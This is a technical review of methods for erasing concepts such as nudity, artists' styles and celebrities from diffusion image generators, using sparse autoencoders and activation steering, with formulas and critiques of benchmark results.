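Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, argue that one feature per concept is too restrictive when a concept has several aspects or is a combination, such as a dog in cartoon style. Their method, SAEParate, lets each concept keep several features and instead trains the SAE so that different concepts have different overall patterns of activity.

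They first summarise an image at one timestep as a single vector of feature values. A plain average over the 16 × 16 positions would include a lot of background, so they weight each position by how strongly it attends to the concept's words in the prompt:

rᵢ = Σₚ αᵢₚ·zᵢₚ

Here zᵢₚ holds the feature values at position p before TopK, and the weights αᵢₚ add up to one. They scale rᵢ to length one to get uᵢ, so that the product uᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar two patterns are. For each pair of examples i and j with the same label, the contrastive loss is

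−log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/τ) ]

where k runs over all the other examples in the batch. The loss is low when i resembles examples of its own concept and no others. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes the loss very sensitive to similarity: an example with a similarity of 0.9 to i counts about 22,000 times as much in the sum as one with a similarity of 0.2. Each batch includes pairs of neighbouring timesteps of the same concept, so every example has at least one partner.

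Kim and colleagues add this loss, with a small weight, to the ordinary SAE loss. They also give the encoder an extra layer, because a single layer has limited room to rearrange overlapping concepts. In a test with an eighth of the training prompts, they tried each change separately:

| Version | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 |
| Extra layer only | 47.55 | 96.69 | 97.53 |
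| Contrastive loss only | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 |
| Both | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 |

The extra layer doesn't help by itself, but it makes the labels much more effective. Removing the attention weights also lowers UA to 79.41%, which suggests that SAEmnesia may lose some UA by labelling the background along with the object.

In the same small-scale setting, the separation raises the share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct from 17.2% to 21.7%. But the features that SAEParate selects for different objects no longer overlap. SAEParate suppresses one to four features per object, usually with a multiplier between −0.1 and −1.

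### Do the labels help?

The answer for objects depends heavily on which scores one accepts for SAeUron. The table gives UA, in-domain retain accuracy (IRA), CRA and their mean, in per cent:

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, as tested for SAEmnesia | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SAeUron, as published | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SAeUron, as rerun by Kim and colleagues | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.41 |
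| G-SAE | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAEParate | 95.20 | 95.91 | 94.26 | 95.12 |

*SAEmnesia* claims an improvement of 9.22 points over SAeUron, from 82.29 to 91.51. The Turin group got the lower score by running SAeUron's released code and autoencoders. That score is close to the one in SAeUron's preprint but well below the published one, against which the improvement is only about a point and a half. Compared with SAeUron's published results, SAEmnesia erases objects far more often but preserves everything else less well, so its erasure is stronger but hardly cleaner.

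The low baseline might come from harsher settings or from leaving out the autoencoder's reconstruction error. As Cassano and colleagues describe the intervention, neither SAeUron nor SAEmnesia adds this error back. If the software also leaves it out, every patch loses some detail, which would lower the retain scores of both methods.

G-SAE's four scores are almost identical to those of SAeUron's published version, so labels alone evidently don't guarantee an improvement. SAEParate is the best evidence for labels, since it raises UA by more than 16 points while keeping IRA and CRA at about SAeUron's level. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because SAeUron's mean fell slightly when Kim and colleagues trained its autoencoder for as many epochs as their own. SAEParate also narrowly beats SalUn, the strongest weight-editing method on objects, though only in tests by SAEParate's developers.

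UA can still reward a ruined picture. An automated check found visible artefacts in 49.8% of SAEmnesia's images and 43.1% of G-SAE's.

Training on labels makes almost no difference for styles, where SAEmnesia averages 98.19% and SAeUron 98.10%. This fits the idea that erasing objects was harder because each object was split across several features. SAeUron already needed only one feature per style, so there was little to gain.

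The benefit is clearer when several objects are erased. After nine erasures, SAEmnesia had a UA of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But the average of its two retain scores was only 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron, so neither generator would be very useful. When Kim and colleagues erased five objects in sequence, the same average fell to 4.96% with SAeUron but stayed at 87.67% with SAEParate, although two of the five objects still appeared in at least a quarter of the images meant to exclude them.

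Kim and colleagues report their largest gain on erasing combinations of a style and an object. For example, the generator must stop drawing dogs in cartoon style but still draw other dogs and other cartoons. The score averages how well a method removes the combination and how well it preserves images that share its style, its object or neither. SAEParate gets 94.52%, compared with 65.72% for SalUn, 56.93% for SAeUron and 51.59% for their own adaptation of SAEmnesia. SAEParate's training gave it a large advantage on this test, because at least a fifth of every batch came from the 50 combinations being tested, and the loss put extra weight on separating them from images that matched only the style or only the object.

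How specific the labels are also matters. SAEmnesia trained with two nudity prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman". Suppressing one feature left 47 detections of exposed body parts on I2P, compared with 743 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing two features left 9, fewer than the 18 that SAeUron left after suppressing 205 features.

### Concepts without a label

Labelled training assumes, in the words of the Turin group's *SAEmnesia* slides, that "we know in advance the concepts to remove". A company that wants to block nudity knows that in advance, but it doesn't know which artists will ask next year for their styles to be removed. An unlabelled SAE is attractive partly because the same dictionary should also work for requests nobody foresaw, and training with labels gives up part of that advantage. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because Cywiński and Deja trained their unlabelled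 dictionary on prompts that named the benchmark's concepts, so it wasn't fully general either.

The labels needn't be detailed. Kim and colleagues trained an SAE to remove golden retrievers using two labels, one for the target and one shared by 13 other breeds. Afterwards, a classifier recognised no golden retrievers but still recognised the other breeds in 77.2% of images, compared with 33.1% for SAeUron. Kim and colleagues still had to choose the target before training.

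If a request to erase a new concept arrives later, the operator can retrain the SAE with the new label, which takes about 20 hours on one data-centre graphics card for SAEParate's style autoencoder. *SAEmnesia* recommends a more practical option that takes less compute. The operator runs a few prompts with the new concept and suppresses the existing feature that scores highest, as SAeUron does anyway.

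To test that option, the developers of SAEmnesia and SAEParate each repeated SAeUron's experiment with unseen styles:

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, as tested for SAEmnesia | 50.69 | 68.11 | 98.16 |
| SAEmnesia | 53.07 | 69.93 | 98.26 |
| SAEParate | 72.60 | 68.49 | 98.40 |

*SAEmnesia* presents its result as evidence that the mapping from concepts to features transfers to unseen concepts. The 2.4-point gain in UA is weak evidence, because the method's UA on objects varies by about as much between random seeds. SAEParate does better, but it still fails to erase more than a quarter of the targets, and all three methods spoil nearly a third of the other styles. Erasing a new style therefore still requires retraining, even when the autoencoder was trained with labels on the old ones.

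Neither paper repeats the test with unseen objects. SAeUron performs worst on objects, and labels help most there, but it remains unclear whether any of the improvement extends to objects without labels.

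## Can a concept be removed in the text encoder, before the image is generated?

The autoencoders described so far work on activations from inside a U-Net, so each fits only one denoiser. But several image generators may use the same text encoder, which runs only once, before the first denoising step. Removing the concept from the encoder's output requires no change to the denoiser, whatever its design.

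*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) both apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This encoder comes from CLIP, the model used to compute the CLIP score, and has 12 transformer blocks.

Tian and colleagues argue that the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that the encoder produces, contributes most of an image's meaning, so removing a concept there should be enough. They add that most methods that edit the U-Net do so by changing how its cross-attention layers process the text. A U-Net also runs about 50 times per image, so even a small change inside it can have unexpected effects. Kim and Ghadiyaram argue that one SAE could serve several generators, because most generators rely on a handful of text encoders even though their denoisers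 and training images differ.

### Features that belong to one concept

In Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), Tian and colleagues train the SAE on the residual stream from the eighth block, which is the vector that the block passes to the next one for each token. The SAE has 524,288 features, of which 64 can be active for a token. SAEs with fewer features learned less specific ones and were worse at distinguishing erased concepts from retained ones. At this size, the SAE has about 805 million parameters, nearly as many as the generator.

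It is still quick to train. The training set for celebrities and artists has 57,000 short texts, made up of 30,000 COCO captions and sentence templates filled with the names of 200 celebrities and 200 artists. Training took 56 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, far less than for SAeUron, and needed no stored activations.

To find the features for "Bill Clinton", the software encodes the name and records each feature's highest value on any of its tokens. The features with the largest values form the set F(c). The software does the same for every concept r on a list of concepts to retain, then discards any feature that appears in both places:

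F̂(c) = F(c) \ ∪ᵣ F(r)

If "nudity" and "person" both activate a feature for the human body, for example, the rule removes that feature from the nudity set so that the generator can still draw people. To erase several concepts at once, the software combines their feature sets.

This rule is stricter than SAeUron's score because it would exclude a feature that cats share with dogs once dogs were on the retain list. But each addition to the list can leave fewer features to suppress, and a concept that closely resembles those on the list might have none.

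### The reconstruction error as a gate

To erase the concept, the software multiplies the values of the selected features by a negative number γ and decodes the result. Tian and colleagues judge from example images that a γ of −2 is enough for celebrities and artists, and −4 for nudity.

The SAE's reconstructions are imperfect, so using them for every prompt would slightly alter harmless images too. ItD therefore has a gate that compares the original embedding e with the edited reconstruction ê. If the squared distance ‖e − ê‖² is above a threshold, ItD passes on ê. Otherwise it passes on e unchanged.

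The distance reveals the concept because the edit itself increases it. Suppose a name activates one selected feature with a value of 2. With γ at −2, the new value is −4, so the reconstruction shifts by six times the feature's direction. A prompt that activates none of the selected features shows only the SAE's ordinary error. (The published formula has the inequality the other way round, which would edit the harmless prompts and let the celebrities through. It must be a slip, since a more negative γ makes the gate more accurate.)

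Tian and colleagues call the SAE a zero-shot classifier because they never train it to classify prompts, though they do have to set the threshold. When they set it so that no target gets through, and γ is below −2, the gate does not act on more than 95% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that real users typed into Stable Diffusion. Some of the prompts it does act on may be correct detections, because users often name artists.

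### Celebrities, styles and nudity

In the first test, Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once and used a face classifier to check which of them were still recognisable. The comparison includes MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with small adapters; CPE, which trains a gated module for each concept; and AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder to withstand adversarial prompts.

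| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | FID on DiffusionDB prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.30 | 10.39 | 9.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00 | 2.84 | 63.61 |
| MACE | 3.29 | 84.64 | 11.10 |
| CPE | 0.37 | 88.26 | 4.18 |
| ItD | 0.00 | 89.12 | 0.91 |

The classifier recognises the other celebrities as often as in the unmodified model's images. This is limited evidence, because those 100 people were on the retain list and in the SAE's training data. When the gate leaves a prompt unchanged, the image is identical to the original, so the score mainly measures whether the gate can distinguish familiar names. DiffusionDB is a fairer test because this SAE was not trained on its prompts. The FID there evidently measures the distance from the unmodified model's images, and ItD changes them least.

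AdvUnlearn also acts on the text encoder, but it ruins images of almost all the celebrities it should keep. Working there evidently isn't enough to protect other concepts, and much of ItD's precision probably comes from its gate. But each test prompt names only one person. If a prompt names both an erased celebrity and a retained one, the gate should react to the erased one, and the edit could also affect the retained one.

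When Tian and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles at once, the CLIP score for those styles fell from 29.72 to 19.88, slightly below CPE's 20.67. A low score can also mean that the picture has little to do with the request. In their comparison of blocks, erasing a style at any of several later blocks, including the one they chose, turned an image without people into a photo of a person. The results were better for celebrities. A request for an oil painting of Adam Driver still produced an oil painting of a person. Like SAeUron, ItD has no anchor concept to determine what replaces the erased one.

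For nudity, they trained another SAE on COCO captions and 10,000 explicit user prompts, and used the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" to select features. Detections of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 743 to 18, the same number as with SAeUron in the *SAEmnesia* comparison. Ten of the 18 were male genitalia, up from seven with the unmodified model. The CLIP score on COCO fell from 31.02 to 30.42, whereas erasing celebrities had not changed it, so the nudity gate probably reacts to some everyday captions.

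ItD adds only about 0.2% to the time needed to generate an image, because the SAE runs once per prompt. Erasing another name takes no retraining if the SAE already has features for it. But Tian and colleagues did not test erasing any celebrity or artist who wasn't in the training data.

### A fixed shift to the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram do not pass the user's prompt through the SAE at all. They encode a phrase that describes the unwanted concept, then shift the prompt's embedding x away from it:

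x′ = x + D(λ·z(c))

Here z(c) holds the phrase's feature values, D is the decoder matrix, and λ sets the strength. A negative λ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. For nudity, the phrase is a list of words such as "naked", "nude" and "topless". For violence, it is "violence, blood".

Because the decoder is linear, the formula adds λ times a fixed set of vectors, one for each token position. The method therefore closely resembles steering with a fixed direction, and uses the SAE only to construct that direction. It has no gate, so it applies the same shift to every prompt, whether for a teapot or a nude.

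The nudity SAE is much smaller than ItD's. It has 3,072 features, with 32 active at a time during training, and works on the tenth block. For steering, Kim and Ghadiyaram drop the limit of 32 because it discarded information that the erasure needed. They call the features "monosemantic", meaning that each stands for a single concept, but the steering doesn't depend on that because the shift can include any number of features. The shift is more like a filtered copy of the phrase's embedding. The filtering seems to matter, because in their example images, subtracting the phrase's embedding directly left some nudity or damaged the picture.

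They measured the share of I2P images that contained nudity, along with general quality on COCO. TraSCE, the closest rival, is a modified form of negative prompting:

| Method | Images with nudity (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8 | 16.71 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 0.87 | 17.99 | 30.2 |
| Negative prompting | 0.74 | 18.33 | 30.1 |
| TraSCE | 0.45 | 17.41 | 29.9 |
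| Concept Steerers | 0.36 | 18.67 | 30.8 |

About 17 images, or 0.36% of the 4,703 prompts, compares with 21 for TraSCE and 35 for negative prompting. Kim and Ghadiyaram also trained the SAE on the I2P prompts and chose its block, size and λ by their results on the same benchmark, so a lead of four images is weak evidence that the method works better than TraSCE. The better argument for the method is that it keeps images closer to their prompts than the other methods do and raises the time per image only from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds, while TraSCE takes 15.62 seconds.

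A small user study also found no loss of quality. The 22 participants saw pairs of harmless images and chose the steered one 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. Stronger shifts can still alter unrelated details, such as the design of a bench in a winter scene.

In their developers' own tests, both methods hold up well against adversarial prompts for nudity. The results for violence are much weaker. On a set of adversarial prompts, a classifier still labelled 43.73% of the steered images violent.

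### One autoencoder for several denoisers

Kim and Ghadiyaram call their method model-agnostic and also show it on SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [dev]. But they trained new SAEs for each model's encoders, and their only results for these two models are example images. This shows that the method works on other generators with newly trained SAEs, not that an existing SAE can be reused.

The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from image editing. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) trained one SAE on 12 million prompts, using the output of T5, a text encoder that FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 share. To make a woman in an image laugh, the method finds the features that separate "a woman laughing" from "a woman" and adds them to the token for the woman. The resulting edit directions worked on both generators without retraining. The evidence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is again a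 set of pictures, and the edits add or change attributes rather than erase concepts.

Image generators that share T5 can also receive the prompt through other encoders. *Tiny-Engram* (2026) describes the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 3.5 as receiving token vectors from T5 and two CLIP encoders, along with a pooled CLIP vector. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) lists both CLIP and T5 as encoders of FLUX.1. In both models, a concept removed by an SAE on T5 could therefore still reach the denoiser through CLIP.

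The T5 route may well be more important than the CLIP route. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests classifiers that use text tokens inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 to detect whether a requested object is missing from the image. They worked well on the T5 tokens and poorly on the CLIP tokens. However, the experiment didn't involve erasing concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a concept could still get through CLIP.

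*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a related method, SAFREE, which moves the prompt's embedding away from unsafe directions without an SAE and also adjusts the denoising. SAFREE reduced nudity detections from 406 to 58 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 351 to 79 on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 460 to 166 on FLUX.1, so it works less well on the newer two generators. UCE, which edits weights, was also less effective on FLUX.1, where 162 detections remained, so the weaker results aren't confined to methods that act on the text.

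A method that acts only on the text encoder also has no information about the picture as it forms. SAeUron can suppress a cat in the patches where it appears, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. The denoiser also has associations of its own. When Kamenetsky and colleagues added a beard to a woman, the generator turned her into a man. Similarly, a denoiser might draw a nude because it associates a painter's name with nudes. The low scores on I2P, where most prompts contain no explicit words, suggest that this happens less often than one might expect, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

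A multimodal diffusion transformer keeps updating its text tokens as it generates the image, so a concept missing from the prompt's embedding could still return. SHIFT edits the text tokens inside the denoiser rather than in the text encoder.

Finally, the content of some images doesn't come from the prompt. Kamenetsky and colleagues also edit real photographs by computing a starting noise from which the generator can reproduce the photo, then changing the text embedding. The person in the photo remains recognisable throughout. If that person were a celebrity meant to be erased, but the prompt didn't name them, the text encoder would have no name to remove.

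### Why T5 makes separation harder

A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so a word's vector also reflects the words around it. In CLIP, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so in "a portrait of Bill Clinton at a desk", the vector for "desk" can contain information about Clinton but the vector for "portrait" cannot. In T5, every token can receive information from the whole sentence, so the vector for "portrait" can contain information about him as well.

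Zhou and colleagues tested for the effect of this difference by setting some of the text's value vectors to zero in the denoiser's attention layers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the vectors of the content words removed Snoopy, while zeroing those that mark the end of the text worked better for nudity. On FLUX.1, neither reliably removed the target, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to T5 spreading a concept over the entire sentence. Their explanation is plausible, but FLUX.1 also has a different denoiser and a second text encoder, and the published evidence is a few example images.

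CLIP also has this problem, so the two encoders differ only in degree. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that its method does small but consistent damage to concepts it should preserve, and attributes this partly to the mixing of tokens in CLIP.

More mixing would cause two problems for ItD. The method selects features from the concept's name alone, so it could miss traces of Clinton that T5 stores in the vector for "portrait" using other features. And if the vectors of different concepts share more context, the retain list is likely to remove more of the features needed for erasure.

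The size of T5's embeddings is another obstacle. *EraseAnything++* (2026) puts a T5 embedding at 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 18 times as much data as CLIP's 77 vectors of 768. If ItD's dictionary grew in proportion to vector length, the SAE would have about 23 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as FLUX.1. Kim and Ghadiyaram used only 65,536 features on T5, as did Kamenetsky and colleagues, which is a far smaller dictionary relative to vector length than ItD's.

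Yet T5's vectors are local enough for some edits. Kamenetsky and colleagues can make one person in a picture older by editing a single token, and the person next to them stays the same age. Erasing a face is probably harder, because it means finding every token that still carries information about the face.

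## How does a single steering direction remove a concept?

A steering direction is the average difference between activations with and without a concept, so computing it requires no autoencoder. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) computes such directions for the outputs of a U-Net's cross-attention layers and reduces the part of each output that lies along them. Computing the directions for a cartoon character took 7 minutes with a distilled version of the SDXL generator. Each of SAeUron's autoencoders took more than a day to train, but each covers many concepts.

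The idea comes from language models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, trace it to several methods from around 2023. ActAdd, by Turner and colleagues, takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts and adds it to the model's activations as it generates text. Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs to reduce the effect of any one pair's peculiarities. Kenneth Li and colleagues used a similar shift to make a model's answers more truthful. These methods apply the same shift regardless of the activation, which suits images poorly because usually only some patches of an image show the concept.

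### Computing the direction

CASteer changes the vector that each cross-attention layer outputs for each patch, because the prompt enters the U-Net only through these layers. Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering the self-attention or feed-forward layers instead produced images unlike those the model normally generates, and that steering the keys and values left much more of the concept in the image.

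They also prove that, for small changes, steering these outputs can do anything that steering the prompt's embedding can. The reverse doesn't hold because an embedding has far fewer numbers than the outputs of all the layers together, so most changes to the outputs don't correspond to any change in the embedding.

To find the direction for Snoopy, the cartoon dog, they use 50 prompt pairs such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird), with the same starting noise for both prompts. For nudity they combine 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings, which gives 210 pairs. At each layer and each denoising step, they average the outputs over all patches and all pairs. If m⁺ is the average with the concept and m⁻ the average without it, the direction is

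f = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

Dividing the difference by its length gives f, a vector of length one. (The published formula divides by the squared length, but the rest of the method requires a length of one.) Each layer has its own direction at each step. Gaintseva and colleagues repeated the calculation with separate sets of prompts and found that 50 pairs were enough for stable results.

The subtraction should cancel everything the two prompts have in common, but some of it remains. To see what a direction contains, researchers replaced the outputs of all cross-attention layers with the directions themselves and generated images. The directions for "hat", which came from pairs such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", produced pictures of girls in hats. Subtracting such a direction may therefore remove more than the hat.

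### How far to move each activation

The simplest intervention, c′ = c − αf, subtracts the same multiple of the steering direction f from the output c for every patch, but it works badly. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an α of 2 lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 78.5 to 72.7. With the direction for nudity, the same α worsened the FID on everyday captions from 14 to 55. The shift evidently needs to be larger on patches that show the concept and zero on patches that don't, such as sky.

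CASteer therefore estimates how much of the concept each patch contains. Since f has length one, the dot product ⟨f, c⟩ is the component of c along f. In a heat map for SDXL, this value is high on the patches that become Snoopy and low throughout pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. The rule makes the shift proportional to it:

c′ = c − β · max(⟨f, c⟩, 0) · f

If f is (1, 0) and c is (3, 4), their dot product is 3. With β at 1, the result is (0, 4), which has nothing left along f. With β at 2, it is (−3, 4), a mirror image of c with the same length, 5. Gaintseva and colleagues use 2 in their main experiments because the reflection preserves the activation's length and everything at right angles to f. Smaller values erase less, so making the component along f negative seems to help, as it did with SAeUron's negative multipliers. In the Snoopy test, the proportional rule lowered the CLIP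 score to 48.5.

The max in the formula, which the paper calls clipping, limits the rule to patches with a positive component along f. Without clipping, a component of −1 would become +1 when β is 2 and +3 when β is 4, adding the concept to a patch that lacked it. On an image generator called SANA, raising β from 2 to 4 increased detections of exposed body parts from 9 to 21 without clipping, but detections stayed at 2 with it. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that the increase happened because negative components became positive.

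Without clipping, the rule is a matrix multiplication, c′ = (I − βffᵀ)c, where I is the identity matrix. If the same direction is used at every denoising step, an operator can multiply the layer's last weight matrix by this matrix once and save the result. The generator then runs at its normal speed, and users who receive the file can't disable the erasure just by leaving out the steering code. This makes CASteer a form of weight editing, but it loses its gate and can no longer be switched on and off for each prompt.

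Which layers to steer depends on the concept. Steering a single layer has a negligible effect. On SDXL, steering only the last 36 cross-attention layers removed Van Gogh's style and changed other artists' styles less than steering every cross-attention layer did. But it left much more of Snoopy in the picture. Cywiński and Deja saw the same contrast between styles and objects.

### What CASteer removes

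On the I2P prompts, CASteer reduced detections of exposed body parts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 646 to 7, or to 12 without clipping. It did little harm to images generated from COCO captions. FID improved from 14.04 to 13.02, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 31.09.

Steering also works better than SAeUron on broad concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the directions for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking, sexual and illegal content into one. This direction reduced the share of I2P images that the Q16 classifier labels inappropriate from 48.9% to 25.6%, whereas SAeUron barely changed the share in a test by its developers. Averaging over whole images may capture a concept like harassment, which no single patch shows. A quarter is still a large share, though, and ESD does slightly better on hate and harassment.

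For artists' styles, GPT-4o classified whether each image was in the style that its prompt named. Erasing Van Gogh's style reduced the share of matching images from 95% to 25% for prompts with his name. It also reduced the share for four other famous artists, from 95% to 86%.

CASteer can remove a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. Given the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland", a generator with SPM's adapters often still draws Mickey Mouse, because SPM responds to the prompt's wording. In a study with 185 judgements on such prompts, people said CASteer removed more of Mickey than SPM in 84% of cases and less in 2%. CASteer responds to the prompt's effect on each patch, which is probably similar whether the prompt names Mickey or only describes him.

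### When other concepts lie along the same direction

Gaintseva and colleagues also measured how much erasing Snoopy changed pictures of other things. They computed FID against the unmodified model's own images, so zero would mean no change. With CASteer, FID was 90 for Mickey and 37 for the unrelated concept "legislator". SPM's values were lower, at 22 and 5.5, but people still found Snoopy in 44% of SPM's images, compared with 3% of CASteer's.

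Part of the trouble is that the gate's threshold is zero. The rule treats any positive component along f as a sign of the concept, but the calculation of f doesn't guarantee that patches without the concept have a component of zero or less. Suppose the average activation is (6, 1) with the concept and (2, 1) without it. The direction f is then (1, 0), and even the average concept-free activation has a component of 2 along it. With β at 2, CASteer changes that activation from (2, 1) to (−2, 1).

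In *RASteer* (October 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues found that the gate fired on 65% of the activations from concepts that the generator should keep and missed 21% of those from the target. A higher threshold would spare more of the retained concepts but miss more of the target. In one of their examples, erasing the video-game character Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. They attribute this to overlap, because the direction for one cartoon character contains components that the generator also uses for others.

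### Correcting the direction

RASteer, short for retain-aware activation steering, adjusts the direction before steering with it. The operator lists the concepts to keep, and the software computes a direction for each of them from prompt pairs, just as it does for the target. All the vectors that one can build by adding up multiples of these directions form the retain subspace. The software finds perpendicular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one, that span this subspace. The part of f that lies inside it is

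s = Σ ⟨uᵢ, f⟩ · uᵢ

The squared length of s is the overlap, o. It is 0 if the target has nothing in common with the retained concepts and 1 if f lies entirely inside their subspace. RASteer removes a fraction 1 − o of the shared part and scales the result back to length one:

d = [f − (1 − o)·s] / ‖f − (1 − o)·s‖

The new direction d then replaces f in CASteer's rule, both in the gate and in the shift.

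Take f = (0.8, 0.6) and a single retained direction, (0, 1). The shared part s is (0, 0.6), so o is 0.36 and RASteer removes 64% of s. That leaves (0.8, 0.216), which becomes about (0.965, 0.261) after scaling. For an activation of (0, 5), which belongs to the retained concept, the gate value falls from 3 to about 1.3. Removing all of s would give the direction (1, 0) and a gate value of 0. With β at 2, the activations change as follows:

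| Original activation | Steered along f | Steered along d | Steered with all of s removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained concept, (0, 5) | (−4.8, 1.4) | (−2.5, 4.3) | (0, 5) |
| Target, (4, 3) | (−4, −3) | (−5.0, 0.6) | (−4, 3) |

Steering along f ruins the retained concept. Removing all of s, the shared part, protects that concept perfectly but leaves the target's entire second component, which the generator may be able to use to draw the target. When Wu and colleagues removed the whole shared part, Snoopy remained recognisable in images that should no longer have shown him.

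The choice of 1 − o is a compromise that favours erasure when the two goals conflict most, so the concepts most like the target get the least protection. If the overlap is 0.1, the length of the direction's component in the retain subspace falls from 0.32 to 0.03. At an overlap of 0.9, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, so RASteer is almost the same as CASteer.

A long list of retained concepts could cause the same problem. Adding a concept can only enlarge the subspace, so the overlap stays the same or grows. When it grows, RASteer removes a smaller fraction of the shared part for every concept on the list. The experiments with characters and artists include scores for at most three retained concepts at a time, so we can't tell from them how quickly the protection would weaken with hundreds.

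### How much the correction helps

Wu and colleagues ran all methods through the same pipeline on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected on I2P, and two measures of how much images for COCO captions differed from the unmodified model's. LPIPS estimates how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. RECE repeatedly edits the model's weights, much as UCE does, to catch other embeddings that still produce the target.

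| Method | Detections on I2P | FID on COCO | LPIPS on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 612 | – | – |
| SPM | 608 | 2.57 | 0.022 |
| UCE | 130 | 72.02 | 0.618 |
| MACE | 100 | 27.31 | 0.474 |
| RECE | 83 | 17.36 | 0.380 |
| CASteer | 24 | 17.84 | 0.351 |
| RASteer | 13 | 17.47 | 0.304 |

Both steering methods left far fewer detections than the weight-editing methods or SAeUron, which left 372. The difference between CASteer's 24 and RASteer's 13 is less impressive, because CASteer's developers counted only 7 in their own test and RASteer's count depends on the steering strength β, dropping to 4 at β = 3 and rising to 16 at β = 4.

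The correction also does little for everyday images. RASteer's FID is barely lower than CASteer's, and although its LPIPS is better, the images still differ noticeably from the originals. They do still fit their captions, with a CLIP score of 30.95, which Wu and colleagues describe as essentially unchanged. The gate presumably still fires on many harmless patches, because a list of retained concepts can't include everything that people photograph.

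The results for characters are much stronger evidence that the correction works. After Snoopy was erased, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised him in 35.0% of images with CASteer and 10.8% with RASteer. RASteer also changed Mickey much less, with an FID of 82 instead of 180. For Van Gogh, the two methods erase about equally well (33.3% and 32.9%), but RASteer preserves Picasso better, with an FID of 79 instead of 200. When Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob were all erased, however, the classifier still recognised Mickey in 34.2% of the images generated from prompts for him.

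These tests measure preservation only for concepts on the retain list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that erasure may still harm concepts the list represents poorly. An operator erasing a living artist's style would have to think of the other artists whose styles are most likely to overlap with it, much as Tian and colleagues' method needs a list of celebrities to keep.

### Mapping one distribution onto another

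With β at 1, CASteer sets every positive component along f to zero. But the component isn't necessarily zero when the concept is absent. In the earlier example, it was usually 2. Rodríguez and colleagues instead use data to learn where the activations should end up. Their method, activation transport (AcT), is named after optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

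AcT treats each number in an activation separately. Let the values of one such number be a₁ to aₙ on prompts with the concept and b₁ to bₙ on prompts without it, each sorted from smallest to largest. The method pairs the smallest a with the smallest b, and so on up the list, then fits a straight line to the pairs:

T(a) = m_b + ω(a − m_a)

ω = Σ (aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ (aᵢ − m_a)²

Here m_a and m_b are the averages. (The published formula has the b values in the denominator, which doesn't give the best fit.) If ω is 1, the map adds m_b − m_a, the ordinary difference of means.

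The two approaches give different results when the values are more or less spread out with the concept than without it. Suppose the values are 2, 4 and 6 with the concept and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 without it. The difference of means is −3, and adding it gives −1, 1 and 3. This corrects the average, but two of the three values lie well outside the normal range, and the next layer may respond to them unpredictably. The fitted line has an ω of 0.25 and gives exactly 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Unequal spreads are common in practice. Rodríguez and colleagues found them when they compared a language model's activations on toxic and harmless sentences.

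AcT also has a simple gate. When removing a concept, it changes only values within the range observed on prompts with that concept, because it has no data on where to map the others. It replaces each value a in that range with (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where the user sets the strength λ between 0 and 1. AcT fits the maps one layer at a time, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place. CASteer computes all its directions from unmodified runs, although during steering the later layers receive activations that earlier interventions have already changed.

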